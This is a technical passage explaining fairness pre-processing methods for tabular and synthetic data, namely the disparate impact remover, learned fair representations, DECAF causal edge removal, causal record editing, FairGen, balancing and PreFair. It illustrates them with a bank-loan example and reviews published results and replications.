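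| Fourth | 70 | 50 | 60 | 65 | 55 |
| Highest | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 | 67.5 |

If the bank requires an income of 65, it approves two men and no women on the original values. At λ = 0.5 it approves two men and one woman, and at λ = 1 it approves one man and one woman. After the full repair (λ = 1), any cutoff on income approves equal numbers of men and women.

Feldman and colleagues chose the median because it minimises the total distance the groups' distributions have to move. For two groups, any target between the two values requires the same total movement, and the midpoint splits it evenly between the groups. Feldman and colleagues also describe a version of partial repair that changes people's values only to ones already in the data, and it performed about as well.

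The method preserves order within a group but not between groups. The man who earns 50 drops to 45, while the woman who earns 50 rises to 60. Whether this is reasonable depends on what the feature measures. Feldman and colleagues compare their approach to a Texas rule that admits the top 10% of every high school class to the state university. The rule is based on the idea that rank within a school is a better sign of ability than a raw comparison across schools. The same argument could apply to a test that underrates one group, but it is weaker for income, since a man and a woman who both earn 50,000 have the same money to repay a loan.

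The guarantee covers one feature at a time. Suppose that half the men and half the women have a high income, and half of each have many years in their current job. If the men with high incomes are the ones with many years, and the women with high incomes are the ones with few, the two columns together identify sex perfectly, although neither reveals anything about it alone. The disparate impact remover would leave this table unchanged because each column already has the same distribution for men and women.

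The method also requires values that can be ranked. Feldman and colleagues first converted ordered categories to integers and dropped unordered ones, such as occupation. Angelozzi and Arcolezi coded categories as integers, and attribute the method's weak effect in their synthetic-data benchmark to unmet preprocessing assumptions. Yes/no columns are a problem even though they have an order. Suppose 67% of men and 25% of women have a 1. If everyone with the same group and original value must get the same new value, the two distributions can be made equal only by giving everybody one value, which deletes the column's information.

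The loss of predictive power varied widely in Feldman and colleagues' experiments. They measured it with balanced accuracy, the average of a classifier's accuracy on positive and negative cases. On Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair lowered a linear classifier's balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On German Credit, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Feldman and colleagues suspect that the datasets' labels explain the difference. Dataset size may also matter, because German Credit has only 1,000 records, compared with Adult's 48,842, and their procedure uses only as many ranks as the smaller group has members.

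Stronger repair did not always make treatment more equal, either. At some repair levels, the classifier selected the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the other group. A bank should therefore try several values of λ and choose among them using records it has not used for training. On Adult, repairing for sex and race together reduced the classifier's performance about as much as repairing only for whichever of the two reduced it more, though a smaller dataset might not have enough people in each combined group.

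### Learned fair representations

The most drastic of the four methods replaces all the features. Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, describe each person by their similarity to a small set of prototypes, which are artificial records that each stand for a cluster of similar people. The algorithm learns where to put the prototypes. It then measures the distance d between a person's record x and each prototype v_k, and turns the distances into probabilities that add up to 1:

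M_k = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j))

The nearer the prototype, the higher the probability. With five prototypes, a loan applicant's file becomes five numbers.

Suppose the bank uses two prototypes, one with an income of 60,000 and one with 20,000, and an applicant who earns 50,000 gets probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

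The fairness penalty L_z takes the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype and adds up these differences. If men average 0.6 on the high-income prototype and 0.4 on the other, and women average 0.4 and 0.6, then L_z = |0.6 − 0.4| + |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.4. The penalty is zero when men and women have the same average for every prototype.

The reconstruction penalty L_x keeps the new description close to the original data. Each feature is rebuilt as a weighted average of the prototypes, which for this applicant gives 0.7 × 60,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 = 48,000, compared with the true value of 50,000. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between rebuilt and true values over all features and people. Without it, the algorithm could discard everything about applicants that does not help to predict the label, leaving a description of little use for any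 other purpose.

The prediction penalty L_y keeps the representation useful for the bank's decision. The algorithm also learns an approval score between 0 and 1 for each prototype. If the scores are 0.8 and 0.1, the applicant's predicted chance of approval is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The penalty is −ln(0.59) = 0.53 if the officers approved this person and −ln(0.41) = 0.89 if they did not.

Lowering one penalty can raise another. Prototypes that resemble a typical man's career and a typical woman's would describe the applicants well but raise L_z. The weights A_z, A_x and A_y determine how much each penalty counts, and software packages set them very differently. AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, uses five prototypes by default and weights of 50 for fairness, 0.01 for reconstruction and 1 for prediction. Fairlearn's version uses two prototypes and a weight of 1 for each penalty. Two teams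 that run "learned fair representations" with the default settings of different packages may therefore get quite different results.

When L_z is zero, men and women have the same average predicted score, because each score is a weighted sum of the probabilities. In the example above, men average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52 and women 0.38. If both groups averaged 0.5 on each prototype, both would have an average score of 0.45. As with the correlation remover, equal averages do not guarantee equal approval rates at a cutoff. Other classifiers could also still infer sex from the probabilities. Suppose every man has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half the women have 1 and 0 and the other half 0 and 1. The group averages match, but everyone with 0.5 and 0.5 is a man and everyone else is a woman. The chapter *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes a final step that assigns each person to one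 prototype at random according to these probabilities. That would prevent classifiers from inferring sex in this way, but it would add noise.

Zemel and colleagues tested the method on German Credit, Adult and the records of 147,473 patients. It reached lower demographic parity gaps than the earlier methods they tried, with fairly high accuracy. On Adult's test records, men's and women's average probabilities differed by at most 0.0027 for any prototype. In another experiment, they learned a representation for predicting income and reused it to predict age. Accuracy fell by less than 7% compared with a model trained on the original features, and the gap between men and women fell by more than 97%. This supports their idea that an impartial party could build the representation and companies could train whatever they like on it. The experiment used linear models, though, so it does not test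 the loophole.

The bank loses detail and readability. A refused applicant can understand that their income was too low, but not that they were 0.7 similar to prototype 3. Angelozzi and Arcolezi, who used AIF360, found that the method nearly closed the gaps on synthetic data but greatly reduced accuracy. It also occasionally produced a training table that contained only one of the two labels.

### Transforming new applicants in the same way

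A classifier trained on altered features needs features altered in the same way when it makes predictions. If the bank transforms its training table but not new applications, the classifier applies what it learned to numbers that have a different meaning from those in the training table.

If a classifier trained on the fully repaired version of the ten incomes above learns to approve anyone at 60 or more, it approves the top two men and the top two women. The same cutoff approves two men and one woman when applied to the original incomes, so part of the gap returns. The correlation remover has the same problem. The linear regression that gave technical women 0.60 and technical men 0.49 gives anyone with an uncorrected value of 1 a score of 0.53. It approves everyone with a technical job, so the gap is 42 points, the same as with suppression. The software reports no error in either case, because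 the columns have the same names and plausible values. The mistake is easier to notice with prototypes, since the number of columns usually changes.

The bank should learn the transformation from the training records, store it, and apply it unchanged to test records and new applicants. Learning a new transformation from the test records would make an applicant's repaired income depend on who else applied that week, and an applicant processed alone would have no meaningful rank.

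Fairlearn supports the stored approach. Its correlation remover learns the regression in a *fit* step and applies it to any table in a *transform* step. The *transform* step requires the same columns as *fit*, including the protected attribute, and raises an error if the number of columns differs. Fairlearn's prototype method takes the protected attribute only in the *fit* step. If the user forgets to supply it, the algorithm leaves out the fairness penalty without raising an error.

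In AIF360, learned fair representations have separate steps for learning the transformation and applying it. For the disparate impact remover, AIF360's documentation describes only a combined step that learns from a table and repairs it at once. According to the documentation, test data receive the same transformation as the training data only if each group's features have the same distribution in both. The source code of an earlier AIF360 release builds a new repair from each table it receives and stores nothing for later use. It also leaves the protected attribute in the repaired table, so a user who does not delete that attribute gives the classifier the information the repair was meant to hide. The MATLAB version of the remover, from MathWorks, stores the transformation, and its documentation tells users to transform both the training and the test data.

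Liu and colleagues ran the correlation remover and the disparate impact remover at full strength, and write that they changed only the training data from their baseline runs. If they left the real test records' features unchanged, their results for these two methods mix the effect of the correction with the effect of training on altered features and testing on unaltered ones. This problem does not affect their reweighing results, because reweighing changes no features.

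Transforming new records also raises a legal question. Both removers use an applicant's sex to decide how far to move their income, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical files get different inputs. A US lender that is not allowed to consider sex in its decisions would have trouble defending this. The original version of learned fair representations has the same problem, because it measures distances differently for each group. Zemel and colleagues chose this so that a quality could count for more in a group where it predicts success better.

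None of the methods aims directly at the equal opportunity gap, so a bank that cares about it has to measure it separately.

| Method | What it changes | Gap it targets | Group needed at prediction time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | The weights of training records | Demographic parity | No, unless the classifier takes the protected attribute as an input |
| Suppression | Deletes the protected column | None directly; it prevents different treatment of otherwise identical records | No |
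| Correlation remover | Shifts each feature by a fixed amount per group | Differences in average features, and so in the average scores of linear models | Yes |
| Disparate impact remover | Each numeric feature's distribution within each group | Demographic parity, measured as a ratio | Yes |
| Learned fair representations | Replaces all features with similarities to prototypes | Demographic parity | Yes in the original version, no in Fairlearn's |

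## Removing causal links with DECAF

The methods described so far treat all differences between men and women alike. A bank might instead decide that sex should not affect approval directly or through occupation, but that income should still count even if men earn more on average. It can't make that distinction from correlations, because they don't show which columns influence which others. *DECAF* (Van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) builds its generator around an explicit model of those influences. A user can remove some of them and get an artificial table in which, for example, occupation no longer affects approval.

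### A causal graph of the loan decision

A causal graph has one node per column and an arrow from each column to the columns it directly influences. A column's parents are the columns with arrows into it. Suppose the bank's table now has five columns: sex, job type, income, repayment history and approval. The bank draws these arrows:

- sex → approval, a direct link, because officers treat women less favourably than men with the same file
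- sex → job type → approval, a proxy path, because more men have technical jobs and officers favour those jobs for no good reason
- sex → income → approval, a path the bank considers legitimate, because income determines what an applicant can repay
- repayment history → approval, which has nothing to do with sex

A structural equation gives the value of each column as a function of its parents and a noise term U, which covers everything the table leaves out:

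X_i = f_i(parents of X_i, U_i)

For a worked example, suppose half the applicants are women and each column has two values.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Technical job | 70% | 30% |
| High income | 60% | 40% |
| Clean repayment history | 50% | 50% |

The graph has no arrows between job type, income and history, so these three columns are independent within each sex. The officers approve an applicant with probability

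p = 0.1 + 0.2 × man + 0.2 × technical job + 0.3 × high income + 0.2 × clean history

where each term counts only if the description fits. The structural equation for approval is then "approve if U is less than p", with U a random number between 0 and 1.

The officers approve 72% of men and 38% of women, a gap of 0.34. In the equation, the direct link contributes 0.20 of this gap, the path through job type contributes 0.2 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.08, and the path through income contributes 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.06. An ordinary generator is trained to reproduce the whole gap.

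### How DECAF generates a table

DECAF replaces each structural equation with a small neural network. The network for column i receives only that column's parents and some random noise Z, which plays the part of U:

X̂_i = G_i(parents of X̂_i, Z_i)

The bank has to supply the graph. DECAF then generates a row one column at a time, each after its parents. It starts with sex and repayment history, which have no parents, continues with job type and income, and finishes with approval. Such an order exists if no chain of arrows leads back to where it started.

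DECAF trains these networks as a GAN. The discriminator, a network that learns to separate real rows from artificial ones, scores complete rows, so the small networks train together even though each receives only its own parents as input. DECAF uses a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, which penalises the discriminator if its score changes too steeply between similar rows. This keeps the scores informative while the artificial rows are still unrealistic.

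DECAF removes causal links after training. To cut the arrow from sex to approval, it gives the approval network a randomly drawn sex instead of the row's own. A row for a woman still has "female" in the sex column, and a job type and income generated for a woman. But in this example the approval network receives "male" half the time, whoever the applicant is. No network needs retraining, so a bank can train DECAF once and then generate several tables with different cuts. Van Breugel and colleagues suggested that the same method would work in other generators, and Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, have since confirmed this for several kinds.

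### Three definitions of fairness and the arrows they remove

DECAF supports three definitions of fairness, and each requires different cuts.

Fairness through unawareness means that the classifier does not use the protected attribute. In the loan graph, it requires cutting only the link sex → approval.

Demographic parity requires cutting every path from sex to approval. DECAF cuts the last arrow in each path, which here means the arrows from sex, job type and income into approval.

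Conditional fairness means that predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people who have the same values in the columns the user declares admissible. If the bank declares income admissible, it cuts the arrows into approval from sex and job type and keeps the one from income. Golob and colleagues repeat two examples from the DECAF paper. A path from education through a résumé to a job offer can stay because the résumé is admissible, but a path from race through postcode to a loan is redlining and must be removed.

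Suppose a classifier learns the approval probabilities in each synthetic table perfectly and approves every real applicant whose probability is above 0.55, the overall approval rate.

| Cuts made for | Approval probability in the synthetic table | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 0.1 + 0.2 × man + 0.2 × technical + 0.3 × high income + 0.2 × clean history | 74% | 26% | 0.48 | 72% |
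| Fairness through unawareness | 0.2 + 0.2 × technical + 0.3 × high income + 0.2 × clean history | 65% | 35% | 0.30 | 71% |
| Conditional fairness | 0.3 + 0.3 × high income + 0.2 × clean history | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 68% |
| Demographic parity | 0.45 + 0.2 × clean history | 50% | 50% | 0 | 60% |

The constant grows because each cut replaces a column's effect with its average. Accuracy is the share of the officers' real decisions that the classifier matches, and approving everyone would score 55%. Without any cuts, the classifier widens the gap in the officers' decisions from 0.34 to 0.48, because the cutoff turns moderate differences in probability into approvals or denials.

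Under conditional fairness, the classifier approves exactly the applicants with a high income. The remaining gap of 0.20 comes from the difference in income between men and women, and it disappears when the bank compares men and women at the same income level. Whether that is good enough depends on why women earn less. If employers underpay them, treating income as admissible carries that discrimination into lending. There is much room for choice in which columns to admit. For the Adult dataset, Golob and colleagues tried three lists, from a broad one that included education, occupation and working hours to a narrow one with only years of education and working hours.

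Demographic parity leaves the classifier with only repayment history. Real tables may have few columns that are unrelated to the protected attribute, so the loss of information can be severe. On the Adult graph that Golob and colleagues drew, demographic parity required removing almost nine links on average. In their tests of four GANs, including DECAF, demographic parity reduced the average AUC on real people from 0.770 to 0.535.

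Cutting sex → approval has a different effect from deleting the sex column. If the bank deletes the column from the real table, job type becomes a stand-in for sex, because applicants with technical jobs are more often men, whom the officers favoured. A classifier would then raise the approval probability by 0.28 for a technical job, instead of the 0.20 that the officers gave it, and the average scores of men and women would differ by 0.18. After the edge cut, job type keeps only the officers' 0.20, and the averages differ by 0.14. In this example, the two classifiers make the same decisions at a cutoff of 0.55, but they could differ at other cutoffs.

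### Why the cuts also work on real people

The classifier learns from artificial applicants but makes decisions about real ones, among whom men still have more technical jobs and higher incomes. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore define a synthetic table as fair only if the best classifier trained on it is fair when applied to the real population. They use two standard ideas from causal theory to prove that a certain condition on the graph guarantees this.

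The Markov boundary of a column consists of its parents, its children, and its children's other parents. Once the boundary's values are known, the rest of the table adds no information about the column. In the original loan graph, the boundary of approval contains all four other columns. After the cuts for demographic parity, the only arrow into approval in the synthetic graph comes from repayment history, so the boundary contains only that column.

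The other idea is d-separation, a way to identify independent columns from a graph. A path between two columns can follow arrows in either direction. If two arrows on the path point into the same column, as in sex → approval ← repayment history, that column is a collider and blocks the path. A path without a collider is open. If every path between two columns has a collider, the columns are d-separated, and they are independent in any data that the graph could produce. Sex and repayment history are independent because every path between them has a collider at approval.

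Holding some columns fixed changes these rules. Fixing a non-collider blocks an open path, while fixing a collider, or anything it influences, opens a path that the collider had blocked. For example, equal shares of all women and men who applied have a clean history, but among approved applicants the shares are 63% of women and 57% of men, because the women needed more in their favour to be approved.

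Let G be the graph of the real data and G′ the graph of the synthetic data after the cuts. The condition for demographic parity is as follows:

If every column in the Markov boundary of the label in G′ is d-separated from the protected attribute in G, the optimal predictor trained on the synthetic data satisfies demographic parity on the real data.

The proof has three steps.

1. The optimal predictor outputs the true probability of the label in the synthetic data, P′(Y = 1 | all columns). By the definition of the Markov boundary, this equals P′(Y = 1 | boundary columns). The predictor is therefore a function of the boundary columns and ignores everything else.
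2. In the real graph, no open path leads from the protected attribute to any boundary column. An open path to the boundary columns as a group would have to end at one of them, so there is no such path either. The boundary columns are therefore jointly independent of the protected attribute among real people.
3. A function of values that are independent of the protected attribute is also independent of it. Real men and women thus get positive predictions equally often, whatever the cutoff.

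Step 2 covers a case that the disparate impact remover failed on, where income and years in the job together identified sex although neither did alone. In a graph of that table, sex would need an arrow into at least one of the two columns. Sex and that column would then not be d-separated, so DECAF would cut the column off from the label even though its distribution is the same for men and women.

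The condition combines two graphs, and that determines which arrows to remove. Suppose the bank removes the three arrows that leave sex instead of the arrows that enter approval. Men and women in the synthetic table then have the same jobs, incomes and approval rate, 55%. But job type and income still affect approval in the table, so the classifier learns to use them, and among real applicants they still depend on sex. The result is the same classifier as under fairness through unawareness, with a gap of 0.30. *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* describes this problem in TabFairGAN, a GAN with a penalty for gaps in its own output. The synthetic data had a small demographic parity gap, but a classifier trained on them could still have a large one on real data.

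The other two definitions have similar conditions. Conditional fairness requires every boundary column to be either admissible or d-separated from the protected attribute given the admissible columns. In the loan graph, income is admissible and repayment history is d-separated. Fairness through unawareness only requires the boundary to exclude the protected attribute. Cutting sex → approval is usually enough, but not if the two have a common child. If the table also recorded the interest rate offered, and the rate depended on both sex and approval, sex would still be in the boundary because it is another parent of the rate. The bank would then also have to cut one of the arrows into the interest rate.

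### What the guarantee assumes

The causal graph has to be correct, but nobody can infer it from the data with certainty. For example, if job type and income are correlated, the same data may fit an arrow in either direction. Golob and colleagues specified their graphs for Adult and COMPAS by hand from domain knowledge, which they describe as standard practice in this field.

A missing arrow in the causal graph can leave a bias that no test on the synthetic table would reveal. Suppose joint accounts are usually in the husband's name, so 60% of men and 40% of women have a clean repayment history on record, and the bank's graph has no arrow from sex to repayment history. After the cuts for demographic parity, the classifier approves everyone with a clean history, and the gap in approval rates between real male and female applicants is 0.20. In the synthetic table the gap is zero, because the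 network that generates repayment history receives no information about sex and produces the same distribution for both sexes.

The graph must also be causally sufficient, meaning that no unrecorded factor influences two or more columns. A related problem arises when the table covers only some people. If branch staff discourage women with a poor repayment history from applying, sex and repayment history are related among applicants although neither affects the other. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) points out that in such cases no causal graph limited to the recorded columns can represent the dependencies correctly.

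The theorem is about an optimal predictor, but the bank will train an ordinary classifier on a limited number of rows. *Achieving non-discrimination in prediction* (2017) proved, also with causal models, that predictions can discriminate even after someone has removed all discrimination from the training data, because the classifier adds errors. The table for fairness through unawareness is especially vulnerable because sex no longer affects approval in it but is still correlated with job type and income. A logistic regression with a standard penalty on large coefficients spreads weight over correlated columns, so it will give some weight to sex. The bank can prevent this by deleting the sex column after the cut, when job type no longer stands in for it. The table for demographic parity is safer, since nothing related to sex helps to predict approval there except by chance.

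Finally, DECAF's small networks have to learn the structural equations well, and several teams have found that they don't. Golob and colleagues compared how often pairs of values occur together in real and synthetic tables, using a distance that is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for no overlap. With no causal links removed, DECAF's version of Adult had a distance of 0.597. A diffusion model based on the same causal graph reached 0.103, so the problem is probably the GAN rather than the graph.

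Sikder, Ramachandranpillai and colleagues (2024), in *FairX*, got similar results with a benchmarking tool that includes DECAF. With sex as the protected attribute, only about 7% of DECAF's artificial Adult records resembled typical real ones, compared with 91% for TabFairGAN. A classifier had an AUC of 0.63 with DECAF's data and 0.80 with the original data. On COMPAS, DECAF looked very fair, because the ratio between the two sexes' rates of positive predictions rose from 0.37 to 0.87, where 1 means equality. But the AUC was 0.45, worse than guessing, so the classifier had little predictive ability. DECAF also had difficulty with student records. Before applying any correction, Liu and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.51 with DECAF's data on one dataset, compared with 0.62 with real data.

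Adult has a relationship column with values like "husband" and "wife". If this column and sex are both parents of income, cutting the arrow from sex means that the income network often receives a male wife or a female husband. The training data contained almost no such people, so the network's output for them is unreliable. Golob and colleagues say this extrapolation to unfamiliar combinations of parents is why even a minor cut can reduce the quality of the data.

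### The original experiments and the attempt to repeat them

Van Breugel and colleagues tested DECAF in two experiments. In one, they used the Adult census records, which contain an existing bias, to generate synthetic tables with the various cuts, and measured the fairness and predictive power of classifiers trained on those tables. In the other, they added a bias to real data and tried to remove it, which let them check the correction against a known answer. For example, if the bank takes a table it considers fair and turns a fifth of the women's approvals into refusals, it knows which link it has created and can compare the corrected data with the original.

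The comparison methods included FairGAN, which aims for fairness by training a discriminator to tell the groups apart and a generator to stop it from doing so. Van Breugel and colleagues concluded that DECAF removed the unwanted bias and, unlike existing methods, still produced high-quality data.

A later team tried to reproduce both experiments in *[Re] Replication Study of DECAF*. Van Breugel and colleagues had released incomplete code, so the team had to rewrite or add large parts of it. For Adult, they reproduced most of the results on predictive power. Their fairness results generally showed the same pattern as the originals, but the numbers were not comparable in absolute or relative terms. They could not reproduce the experiment with the added bias.

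This failure is weak evidence against the method, because the team had changed the experimental setup considerably and found several passages in the paper ambiguous. But it does mean that this team did not independently confirm the experiment with a known answer, which is the better test of whether the cuts remove the right thing. Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, judge DECAF more harshly, citing 2022 work that criticised it for mitigating unfairness poorly.

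Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the most informative independent test of the demographic parity cuts in *CuTS*. They trained a boosted-tree classifier on each synthetic version of the Adult dataset and tested it on real records.

| Training data | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 85.4% | 0.18 |
| DECAF, cuts for demographic parity | 66.8% ± 7.0 | 0.08 ± 0.07 |
| TabFairGAN | 79.8% ± 0.5 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
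| CuTS | 82.1% ± 0.3 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

DECAF's accuracy was below the roughly 76% reached by predicting a low income for everyone. Its gap was less than half of the original one but far from the zero that the theorem guarantees, and it varied a lot between runs. Vero and colleagues were presenting a competing method and had less reason to get the best results from DECAF, but their numbers are consistent with other evidence that its GAN reproduces Adult badly. The theorem applies only to a generator that has learned the structural equations, so these results are stronger evidence against DECAF's implementation than against the idea of cutting causal links.

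### Editing real records instead of generating new ones

A bank that does not need synthetic records can use a causal graph to edit its real ones. Leininger and colleagues compare two methods for doing this. The goal of both is what the researchers call a "fictitious and normatively desired" world, in which the protected attribute has no causal effect on the outcome. In that world, for example, age may still affect a loan decision, but race may not, either directly or through its effect on debt.

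Each method edits the columns in the order of the causal graph, starting with those that sex directly influences, then those that depend on them, and ending with the label. For each column, it finds a woman's rank among comparable women and gives her the value that a man with the same rank would have. For example, if a woman's income exceeds that of 30% of women, her new income exceeds that of 30% of men. The disparate impact remover also preserves ranks, but it edits each column separately, moves both groups towards a midpoint, and doesn't change the labels.

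The two methods differ mainly in how they estimate the ranks. *Fairadapt* uses quantile regression forests, which are groups of decision trees that predict a whole distribution instead of an average. *Residual-based warping* fits a simpler model for each column's average and ranks people by how far their values are above or below its prediction. *Fairadapt* also assigns everyone to the same group, while residual-based warping leaves the group column unchanged.

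Leininger and colleagues first tested both methods in a simulation, where they could generate the ideal world directly. They simulated 25 pairs of credit datasets. In one dataset of each pair, the protected attribute affected debt, credit amount and repayment risk, and in the other it affected nothing. They then tested both methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of the white applicants and 48.6% of the Black applicants, who made up 5.2% of all applicants.

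| Data used for training and testing | Simulation: gap | Simulation: AUC | Mortgages: gap | Mortgages: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real (or simulated as real) | 0.175 | 0.887 | 0.191 | 0.716 |
| Ideal world | 0.013 | 0.897 | unknown | unknown |
| Edited with *fairadapt* | 0.018 | 0.886 | 0.011 | 0.712 |
| Edited with warping | 0.018 | 0.893 | 0.006 | 0.713 |

The gaps in false positives, false negatives and precision were also below 0.04 in every edited dataset, though in the simulation the precision gap was slightly larger after editing (0.025 and 0.029) than before (0.014). These measures normally conflict, but not when both groups have the same share of positive labels, as they do after editing.

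Leininger and colleagues also checked whether the edited data resembled the ideal world. They trained a series of classifiers on unedited data with an increasingly strong penalty for unequal predictions. A stronger penalty lowered the AUC on unedited test records but raised it on both the ideal-world records and the edited ones. This is reassuring in the simulation, but it is a weaker test for the mortgages than it seems, because any edit that equalised the two groups' approval rates would tend to favour classifiers with equal predictions, even if it had changed the wrong people's labels.

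Leininger and colleagues edited the test records too, including their labels, so the small gaps in the table do not describe decisions about unedited people. In the loan example, if the bank edits the women's records perfectly, they have the men's distribution of jobs, incomes and approvals. A classifier trained on this table with the same cutoff of 0.55 approves 74% of the men, and 74% of the women if the bank edits their applications in the same way. If the bank does not edit them, the classifier approves 49% of the women and the gap is 0.25. Editing removes the arrows that leave sex, and the same cut failed in the synthetic table for the same reason. *CausalPre* (2025), another causal method for real data, therefore comes with a stricter evaluation that edits only the training records.

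A bank could edit each new application before scoring it, but it would need to know the applicant's sex or race, which raises legal difficulties. It also could not edit what happens after the decision. The Wisconsin labels record whether a lender approved the loan, so an edited label is an opinion about what the lender should have done. If the labels recorded defaults, a bank could learn little from a good AUC on edited labels about how many borrowers actually repay.

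Leininger and colleagues treated every effect of race on approval as unjust, including the effect through the applicant's debt ratio, though they note that others would allow some of these paths. They also treated gender as an ordinary background variable in the mortgage data, though they acknowledge it could be a second protected attribute. Both choices affect which records the methods change and by how much, and like DECAF's removal of causal links, they depend on the accuracy of the causal graph.

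## Placing the correction before, inside or after the generator

Suppose the bank wants to release a synthetic version of its loan records. It can correct the real records before fitting the generator, restrict which links the generator reproduces, adjust the labels as the generator produces them, or correct the finished table. A researcher who downloads the table can usually only correct the finished version. The bank can choose any of the four options, but it may have to decide before it knows who will use the table or what they will predict.

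### Correcting the real records first

Chaudhary, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022), in *FairGen*, delete real records that seem to carry bias and then train an ordinary generator on the rest. They took the deletion method from Agarwal, Chaudhari and Bhowmik (2022), in *Simultaneous Improvement of ML Model Fairness and Performance by Identifying Bias*. It looks for pairs such as an approved man and a refused woman with nearly identical files. A classifier that does not receive the sex column finds the same file with opposite labels, so Agarwal and colleagues treat such records as a kind of label noise. The original method has four steps:

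1. Drop the columns that correlate with sex, and put the others on comparable scales.
2. Compare every approved man with every refused woman, and flag pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that the values are in identical proportions.
3. Rank the flagged applicants by how many matches they have, and delete those at the top of the list.
4. Reweigh the remaining records, drop the sex column and train the classifier.

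On the real Adult records, Agarwal and colleagues deleted 217 men and 107 women, 1% of each sex. The demographic parity gap of a boosted-tree classifier fell from 0.18 to 0.09, and its accuracy rose from 84% to 85%. The deletions can't explain much of the drop in the gap, because Adult's labels have a gap of 19.5 points and removing 217 high-earning men and 107 low-earning women narrows it by less than one point. The reweighing in step 4 probably caused most of the drop.

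This matters for FairGen, which describes only the deletion. Chaudhary and colleagues used CTGAN and two copula-based generators, deleted 1%, 2% or 3% of the records, and tested classifiers on held-out real records. For Adult, they compared the results with those from uncorrected synthetic data 27 times, across sex, race and the two combined. The ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions moved towards parity in 19 comparisons, but balanced accuracy fell in 17. With one of the copula generators and 1% deletion, the ratio for sex rose from 0.93 to 0.99, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.46, which is worse than guessing. With CTGAN and 2% deletion, the ratio for sex and race combined fell from 0.75 to 0.42. They conclude that the method makes synthetic data fairer whichever generator is used. But they don't report how much results vary between runs, and even classifiers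 trained on uncorrected synthetic data had little predictive power, with balanced accuracies of only 0.53 to 0.63.

A simpler correction is to balance the records. In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) randomly discard records until all four combinations of group and label are the same size as the smallest. In the bank's table of 1,000 applicants, the smallest combination is the 100 approved women, so the bank would keep 100 records from each combination and discard the other 600.

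Bullwinkel and colleagues tested balancing with four differentially private generators: MST, two GANs and an older method called MWEM. Without balancing, the GANs and MWEM often shrank the smallest cell further, and classifiers trained on their output had larger gaps in true and false positive rates. On one income dataset, these gaps were nearly twice as large as with real data. Balancing reduced them with almost no loss of predictive performance. But MST reproduced the size of the smallest cell almost exactly without balancing, and it gave the fairest and most accurate classifiers. A bank that can choose its generator would have improved fairness and accuracy more by switching to MST than by balancing the records.

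Correcting the records first can also weaken the privacy guarantee. Differential privacy limits the effect of changing one row of the generator's input, but a correction can make one person's record affect several rows. If the bank's table lacked one approved woman, balancing would leave 99 records in each of the four cells instead of 100, so her record affects four rows. By the simplest bound, a privacy budget of 1 then becomes about 4. FairGen's deletions have the same problem, since one refused woman whose file resembles those of 40 approved men can change which of the men the method removes.

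*Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf, 2024) gives tighter bounds for common steps such as filling in missing values and removing duplicates. It also cites an attack on a pipeline that removed duplicates, which made the measured privacy parameter more than five times worse. The bounds do not cover balancing by group and label, so a bank that promises differential privacy would have to work out the privacy loss itself or make the correction private too.

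### Keeping a private generator from measuring certain pairs

The bank can avoid this problem by leaving the records alone and restricting the generator. *PreFair* (Pujol, Gilad and Machanavajjhala) restricts which pairs of columns MST can choose for its tree. The user lists the protected, admissible and outcome columns. Before MST starts choosing pairs, PreFair rules out every pair joining an outcome to a column that is neither admissible nor another outcome.

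Any chain of measured pairs from sex to approval must then pass through an admissible column. If income is the only admissible column, sex and approval are independent among synthetic applicants with the same income, apart from small fitting errors. This achieves DECAF's conditional fairness without a causal graph. Ruling out pairs also causes no loss of privacy, because the generator does it using only the user's list, not the records.

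The rule is stricter than necessary. In the loan example, it would also rule out the pair of repayment history and approval, although history is unrelated to sex. Since history is also unrelated to income, the synthetic table would lose the link between history and approval completely. The bank can prevent this by declaring history admissible.

Pujol and colleagues proved that finding the most informative permitted tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They also tried an exhaustive search, but it needs a noisy measurement of every pair of columns. Adult's 14 columns require 91 measurements, while the simple rule needs only 13 private choices. The search did worse because it split the privacy budget so many ways. At ε = 10, its error on pairs of columns was up to 60% higher than MST's, compared with at most about 7% higher for the simple rule.

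With the simple rule and ε = 1, a neural network's demographic parity gap was 62% to 66% of its size under plain MST on all three datasets. Among people with the same admissible values, the gap was 65% of its size under plain MST on Adult, 50% on COMPAS and 23% on a larger census dataset. Accuracy hardly changed on the two census datasets, but on COMPAS it fell to 86% of its level under plain MST. Pujol and colleagues tested on the same real records they had used to fit the generator, so these are not held-out results.

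PreFair's fairness guarantee covers only the outcomes the user lists. If the bank lists approval and a researcher uses the table to predict income, the guarantee doesn't apply. Listing several outcomes uses less of the privacy budget than releasing a separate private table for each, but the bank can list only the outcomes it expects people to predict.

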